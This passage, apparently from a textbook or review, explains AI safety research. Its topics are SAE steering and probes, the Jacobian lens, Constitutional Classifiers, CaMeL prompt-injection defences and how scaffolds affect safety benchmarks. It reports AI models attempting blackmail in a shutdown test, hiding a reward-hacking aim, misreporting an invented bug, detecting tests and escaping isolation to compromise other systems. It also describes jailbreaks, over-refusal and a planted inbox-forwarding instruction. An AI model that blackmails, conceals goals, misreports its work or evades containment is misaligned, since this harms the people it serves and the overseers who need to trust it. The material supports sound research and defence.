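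GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary replies served as counterexamples. The 144 training examples for each concept cost less than a cent in total. The detection test also included harder counterexamples that used a related word in another sense, so a concept about river banks might be tested with a text about a savings bank. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

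For steering, the model answered everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then rated the reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), and the researchers combined the ratings as

*S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)*

A zero on any rating makes the total zero, so a reply that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used five instructions to choose the best one, and reported its score on five others.

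| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
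| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction, beat the SAEs on both tasks. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676 for steering, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts, using the smaller model. The gap between prompting and the other methods was wider on the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, did not improve.

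The probe detected concepts as well as any method but steered worse than the SAEs, which matches the toy example. Using labelled examples to choose an SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. ReFT-r1 is the only one of these single-direction methods that did well on both tasks, probably because it trains its direction for both at once.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Much of the task can therefore be solved from the vocabulary of the generated texts, without the model's activations. The steering scores are low in absolute terms, and with every method, the model followed the instruction less closely as steering strength increased.

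The comparison was also somewhat unfair to SAEs. Their feature labels were written automatically and often describe single words where a more abstract description would fit. For the smaller model, the SAEs were trained on the base version but tested on the chat version. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

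### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags written by people. They used data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They compared these predictions with the real tags, filtered out features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

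They then steered Gemma-2-9B towards those topics. On several sites, the SAE features came close to LoRA's *AxBench* score of about 0.6 for this model, but prompting still scored higher. SAEs are therefore better steering tools than the original results suggested. It is harder to say how much better, because the SAE scores come from selected features and simple topics, while LoRA's score comes from the original list of concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels.

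When the presence of the concept was rated separately, SAE steering scored almost as high as prompting, so most of its remaining deficit must lie in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also found replies that plainly contained the topic but got a concept rating of zero from the language-model judge, so small differences between methods in this benchmark deserve little weight.

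### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning can accidentally give a model a personality trait that its developer never asked for. A prompt is less obviously the right tool for this problem than for requesting a topic. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply difference in means to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. An automated procedure then produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages.

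Comparing the same vector with the model's current activations can show when the trait is appearing, and subtracting the vector during a reply can suppress the trait without retraining. Researchers later made ten such vectors, two for each of psychology's Big Five personality dimensions, and found that adding vectors together combined the traits.

*AxBench* gives some reason for caution about the second use. In its tests, difference in means was the best detector but scored only 0.239 out of 2 as a steering method, and stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well. These figures may not carry over to personality traits, which are a different kind of target from the Golden Gate Bridge. A developer who suppresses flattery this way still needs to test whether the model has become worse at mathematics or coding, because the vector alters every reply, not just the flattering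 ones.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the more practical problem of recognising prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on new prompts from different datasets. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words.

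An ordinary linear probe handled unfamiliar prompts better than detectors built from SAE features. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to have the advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activation values.

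Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original *h*. Performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error contained some of the information a detector needs for new cases. They could not determine whether the SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly or whether harmful intent isn't a combination of a few basic concepts. Similar results from other groups contributed to their decision to make SAE research a lower priority, although one study they cite found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

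The linear probe needs little compute, which makes it attractive for the production safeguards around commercial models. Its near-perfect score shows that information about harmful intent is present at that layer, but because this is only a correlation, it does not show that the probe's direction affects whether the model refuses.

### Concepts that nobody has named yet

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be weaker on tasks like these. It argues that such tasks all start from a known concept, while SAEs are most useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For example, a researcher with thousands of medical records but no hypothesis about which symptoms predict an illness can't train a probe, because they don't know which symptom to train it for.

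Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind. In an early version of their data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the main experiment. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so their comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

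But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results without SAEs, for example by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is sound, and failure at steering is weak evidence against using SAEs for exploration. But discovery needs baselines too, and the question-mark story has no comparison group. A fair test would hide a flaw in a dataset and compare how often people find it with an SAE, with a probe, and by reading examples.

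### Words that a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents another way to read activations, called the Jacobian lens. It shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. The method needs no labelled examples, and each of its directions is already paired with a word.

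To build it, they measure how a small change in the activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would shift the final layer's activations at the same position and every later one. These effects form a table of numbers, called a Jacobian. Averaging the tables over positions and 1,000 prompts gives

*J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]*, with *t′ ≥ t*

The average removes what is peculiar to one prompt and keeps the general tendency. The lens then skips the remaining layers and converts the result into scores for words:

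*lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))*

Here *norm* rescales the activations, *W_U* (the network's final matrix) turns them into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. Swapping the activation's components along "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the new concept's answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

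This is stronger evidence than ordinary steering because the prediction is specific. Damaging the activations could stop the model from outputting 8, but would rarely make it output 6. The swap might still work trivially if the "ant" direction already contained some "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which fits a computation that first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

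The study also helps explain why a good detector can be a poor means of control. The researchers built a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations, much as a difference-in-means probe does, and split it into two parts. The part made up of a few lens directions accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also kept the concept from returning to the lens directions in later layers, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%. A probe may therefore rely mostly on activity that correlates with a concept but has little effect on the answer.

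### Present but not used

Another experiment tested whether a model uses a concept in every task where the concept is present in its activations. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish, without naming the language, and gave it four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. The model now called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

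The swap shows that the model wasn't using the "Spanish" representation to choose the next word when it continued the passage, or at least didn't need it. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens at that point might reasonably have concluded that the model was using it.

Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position produced a similar split between tasks on a larger scale. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely fell, while accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step dropped close to zero at the heaviest setting. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text held the intermediate results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these directions to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and use deliberately.

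The lens leaves most of the network unexplained, since its active directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It can only identify concepts that fit in a single token. In a broader test with 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps involving number words failed especially often. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using these directions.

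### Predicting and correcting behaviour

Such a module is useful for safety work if it reveals something that people would otherwise miss. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the lens, which suggested that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the scenario as a test. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The lens had therefore pointed to one reason for the good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refrained from blackmail in 93% of the altered runs.

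They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score replies during training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or in an older lens that lacks the Jacobian correction. But the researchers knew the aim in advance and counted the words that would reveal it. An auditor who didn't know the aim would have to notice two words among many irrelevant ones. To measure how much the lens helps, researchers would have to give the same model to auditors with and without the lens and compare how many find the aim.

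The study's evidence on correcting behaviour comes from a training method based on the same theory. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical reasoning. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked through those directions. In a second test, which used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the corresponding directions raised it only to 0.23,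 so other causes accounted for much of that improvement.

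## Guarding a model: classifiers and restricted data flow

A probe like the one Smith and colleagues trained can estimate whether a request is harmful, but something has to act on the estimate. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stop a conversation when a trained classifier's score crosses a threshold. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, instead enforces fixed rules about where each piece of data may go. The classifiers guard against users who want dangerous help from the model, while CaMeL protects honest users from strangers who hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads.

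### From written rules to training data

A jailbreak is universal if it gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in some field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reason that a novice building such a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step of a long technical process, so an attack that works on only one question would help little.

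Training the classifiers starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Listing permitted topics keeps the classifiers from learning to block chemistry in general. A model trained only to be helpful generates requests across all the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Other software translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known types of jailbreak, and a language model generates new attacks. The training data also includes harmless conversations from contractors. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

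### Screening the request and the reply

The first system used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier screened the whole prompt. The output classifier estimated, after every new token, the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the threshold were 0.5 and the scores after three successive tokens were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.85, the software would stop the reply at the third token.

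The software can't take back a decision to stop, so a single high score matters more than any number of low ones. The training reflects this. If *z_t* is the classifier's raw output at token *t* and *σ* converts it into a probability, the prediction that training adjusts is

*p_t = (1 − ω)σ(z_t) + ω max_{τ≤t} σ(z_τ)*

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, which shifts the prediction from the current token's score to the highest score so far. Using the highest score from the start would make training unstable, because only one token in each reply would supply a learning signal.

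On a sample of prompts from human testers, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### What people tested and what could be deployed

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, offered up to $15,000 for each report and supplied ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

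One report did seem to succeed at first. The classifier had flagged the reply, but a programming error in the scaffold around it let through up to 128 more tokens.

The second version was cheap and lenient enough to deploy. Its classifiers stopped 95% of a large set of machine-generated attacks about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human testers had not targeted this version. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak, but does not identify which version it defeated.

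Partial protection can still be useful when an attacker needs help with many steps. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The same compounding makes Towers of Hanoi hard for a single model, but here it helps the defender. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which also counts partial answers, and call it illustrative. However, an attacker could retry the missing steps with a different attack, and could find some of them in any library.

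### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful. Among 10 million requests, 100 are then harmful and 9,999,900 are not. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones stops 95. If it also blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 10,000, which is 105 harmless requests for every harmful one. In general, with *π* the share of harmful requests, *t* the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of harmless requests blocked per harmful one caught is

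*f(1 − π) / (tπ)*

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 105 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 53 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 1 |

Halving the false-alarm rate would halve the 105 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught, while catching every harmful request would only lower that number to 100. Blocking a hundred chemistry students may be acceptable if it stops one person from building a weapon, but hardly if it stops one rude poem. A company also can't conclude much about a user from one alarm, because at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of blocked requests are harmful.

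The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and even the companies probably don't know the real share. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so false alarms most affect the students and researchers with the best reasons to ask.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in checking requests and replies with separate classifiers. Some attacks arranged a conversation so that neither the request nor the reply looked harmful without the other. These attacks often made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

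The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the request. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Because passing a conversation on does not refuse it, the first check can afford many false alarms. If the cheap check costs *c₁* per conversation, the thorough one *c₂*, and a share *e* goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

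*c₁ + e·c₂*

The first cascade used a small model that needed about a third of the larger one's compute and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c₂* = 1, the total compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final version replaced the small model with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

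A probe that scores every token can raise a false alarm on any of them. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false high score, a reply of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, the same rate as in the example above. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that only sustained high scores count. They also give more weight in the training error to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise, the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as suspicious.

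When the probe sends a conversation to the second classifier, the final decision combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. These two scores agreed less closely than the scores of two external classifiers did, which probably explains why the combination beat either part alone. Voting among copies of one model lacks this diversity. However, a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier.

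| | First generation, prototype | First generation, deployable version | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testing | about 4,720 hours | none in the original study | 1,736 hours |
| Attack results | no report answered all ten questions | 95% of machine-generated attacks stopped | one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | about 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
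| Added compute | not published | 23.7% | about 1% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, gets answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. There is no figure comparable to the 95% for the share of attacks the successor stops.

Anthropic describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement in false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%, so the new system refuses about a third less often than that version. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%. The compute figures aren't directly comparable either, because the 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4 and the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a more direct comparison, the new classifiers use 3.5% as much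 compute as the older ones, which is still a very large saving.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. The testers' questions and rewards also differed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some against the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools.

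This design does not guarantee that the next attack will fail. Its protection depends on whether the constitution covers the harms that matter and whether new attacks resemble the training examples closely enough. But the model can still answer nearly all other requests, and a developer can add this protection without changing how people use the model.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

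Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in text an agent is only supposed to read. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, and it has no dependable way to obey only the request. A classifier can look for suspicious text, but Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will search for the 1% of attacks that get through. Machine-generated jailbreaks beat the first deployable classifiers 4.4% of the time. If 50 different attacks each had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 89% of the time.

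Willison proposed a structural defence in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The CaMeL paper pointed out that planted text can still corrupt what the quarantined model returns. If that model has to find a client's address in meeting notes, text planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead, and the privileged model's correct plan would then send a confidential document to the attacker.

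CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where data came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a label to every value. The label records the value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy (a small function written in advance) checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

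Labels have to survive when the program combines values. If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, the usual rule is

*sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)*

*readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two standard uses of labels. Reader labels protect confidentiality. If Ana and Bob may read a sales report, and Bob and Carol may read a budget, only Bob may read a summary of both. Source labels protect integrity, meaning that untrusted data should not control important actions. If either document came from a stranger, the summary counts as untrusted too.

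### One email, step by step

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a three-step program.

| Step | Result | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | the email's text | untrusted, from the inbox | always allowed |
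| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | one email address | untrusted, because it comes from the email | the answer must have the form of an address |
| Send the reminder to that address | a sent message | subject and text come from the user's request | the recipient must be trusted |

Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model wrote the program before the email was fetched, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it can only return an address.

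If it returns the stranger's address, the third step fails its check. The interpreter traces the address back to the email and finds that it isn't among the contacts the user has approved, so the system blocks the message or asks the user. The same thing happens if the address is Bob's but Bob is a new contact. CaMeL can't distinguish a correct new address from a wrong one, so the user has to decide. Willison worries about this step because people who have to approve requests all day start approving everything.

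A false address that belongs to another approved contact would pass the check, and the reminder would go to the wrong colleague. If the reminder contained private data, a rule about who may read that data could still block it.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the program. It can also guarantee that data goes only where the policies allow. Neither guarantee depends on recognising an attack, so an attacker can't get around them by rewording the text. The quarantined model can still return a false summary of a document, and CaMeL will label the summary untrusted without correcting it.

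CaMeL's guarantees hold only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter has no exploitable bugs, and someone writes sensible policies and keeps them up to date. CaMeL doesn't stop a user from seeking help with a weapon, because it treats the user's request as trusted. It also works poorly on tasks where the untrusted text has to determine the steps. A human assistant could reasonably be asked to "do whatever is on the to-do list Sam sent me", but a program written before the list is read can't contain the right actions.

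Labels can also miss information revealed by which branch a program takes. Suppose a program sets a public value to 0 and changes it to 1 only if a secret value is 1. When the secret is 0, the change never runs, so the public value keeps its clean label while revealing the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026), a formal analysis of such systems, identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL's tracking. Leaking a single bit rarely matters, but repeating the leak could reveal more.

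### Tasks lost and tokens spent

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models with and without CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write a correct program before seeing any data, which is hard, and better planners seem to lose less. The researchers also had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the privileged model can't look at a result and adjust its program.

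On a separate set of 949 attacks per model, average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so it is unclear whether a strong model needs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and that in large tests where attackers adapt to the model, they have broken every leading model tested. That seems right, but a company using a strong model still has to decide whether protection against attacks that its own tests might never reveal is worth a definite loss of completed tasks.

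*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, found a larger loss of performance on ordinary tasks when it reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The adapter used to connect CaMeL's published code to the benchmark may account for some of the failures, and a rival's developers have little reason to tune CaMeL.

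CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. A cheaper model can do some of the work, since extracting an address is easier than planning. A small quarantined model could even run on the user's computer, so the company that hosts the privileged model would never receive the contents of the emails.

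### When one agent instructs another

In the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed a boundary between agents. A coordinating agent put text from an untrusted source into its request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model received the planted text as a trusted instruction, even though each agent had followed its own rules correctly.

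The researchers prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, some request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan if agents can pass tool results along in their instructions. Their fix gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data channel. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average. All these experiments switched off CaMeL's data policies, which are its rules on where data may go, so they tested only the protection of the plan.

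Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limit, which is that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time while the program is already running. Their extension converts the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and checks them before the first tool call. A bank's rule might read

*AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))*

where *AG* means "at every point on every path" and "tainted" means influenced by untrusted data. The method can also require that something eventually happens, such as closing every incident ticket, which a check on a single call can't express. When a plan fails, the checker returns the offending path and the model tries to repair the plan. The diagram simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

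*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a more flexible planner, FIDES, which chooses one action at a time while the software hides untrusted results from it. Its developers report only a modest loss in completed tasks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to guard. A policy can refer to a clearly defined action such as sending money, but a click might close a window or delete a folder, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering every situation it could foresee. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Some small open-weight models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the prescribed routine of looking,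 checking and then acting made up for weak planning.

The guarantee is also narrower here. An attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but a misleading screen can make the vision model report something false, and the agent then follows the wrong branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues tested defences such as having a second model confirm the first one's report. They accept that any such check will be probabilistic, and CaMeL was meant to avoid relying on that kind of protection.

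### Permissions, sandboxes and labels

Data-flow labels are a third kind of control, alongside the permissions and sandboxes of an ordinary harness. In Gertler and colleagues' example, the sandbox confines a research agent to one project folder and certain websites. Within those limits, its permissions let it search and read freely but require approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form.

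Suppose hidden text leads an email agent to send a confidential report to a stranger. A sandbox would not stop the email, because the agent needs access to the mail server to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes this point and recommends using CaMeL's checks alongside a sandbox. A rule that the recipient must be one of the report's permitted readers would block the message even if nobody noticed the hidden text.

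The labels in turn depend on the sandbox, because they exist only inside CaMeL's interpreter. A process that escaped the sandbox and contacted the mail server directly would bypass the policy checks. Containment needs testing too, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems belonging to other organisations.

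## Does a scaffold change a model's safety behaviour?

Classifiers and CaMeL are scaffolding designed to prevent harm. Most scaffolds are built to get work done, but they may still change how safely a model behaves. Developers often measure bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by sending questions to the bare model, while many customers use the model inside an agent. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether the scores carry over to the model inside a scaffold.

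### The same questions in four set-ups

The study used 2,617 items from four benchmarks, three of which are multiple-choice tests. BBQ has questions about short passages that invite stereotyped answers, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In the sycophancy items, an invented user states strong opinions and then asks for the model's view. The fourth benchmark, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model loses points for answering a dangerous request or refusing a harmless one.

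Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, worked through the items in four set-ups:

- Direct: a single call containing the question.
- ReAct: a loop of up to five steps with a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt.
- Multi-agent: a second call to the same model criticises the first answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the model may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: one call splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

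This gave 60,112 scored answers after exclusions. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but added the sycophancy items and the sixth model later. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the rest after software had removed signs of which scaffold had produced them.

An ordinary significance test can show that an effect isn't zero, but not that it is too small to matter. Gringras therefore also used an equivalence test. A scaffold counts as equivalent to direct calls if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 2 percentage points of zero, a margin set in advance. The interval for ReAct runs from −1.19 to −0.30 points, so its effect is probably real but negligible.

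Models gave safe answers to 75.9% of the items in direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% in the multi-agent set-up, which also passed the equivalence test. With map-reduce, the rate was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than in direct calls (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

### What the averages hide

Scaffold type explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. This comparison is weaker evidence against scaffold effects than it looks. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some tests are much harder than others. In direct calls, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the BBQ items but only 33.8% of the sycophancy items. As with the coding benchmarks, a sizeable effect can also explain a small share of the variance. When only direct calls and map-reduce are compared, the 7.3-point loss explains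 about 0.7% of it.

Averaging over models hides even more. The table gives the share of sycophancy items on which each of the five models with usable data resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
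| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

The average change is 0.4 points, although Opus lost more than 16 points and Llama gained more than 16 on the same items. One possible reason is how much of the user's profile reached the workers, the calls that answer the sub-questions. A worker that isn't given the user's views can't easily tailor its answer to them. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of the items, and Llama for 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 18.7% of the items where it had repeated these details and 46.0% of the others. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

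### One question through map-reduce

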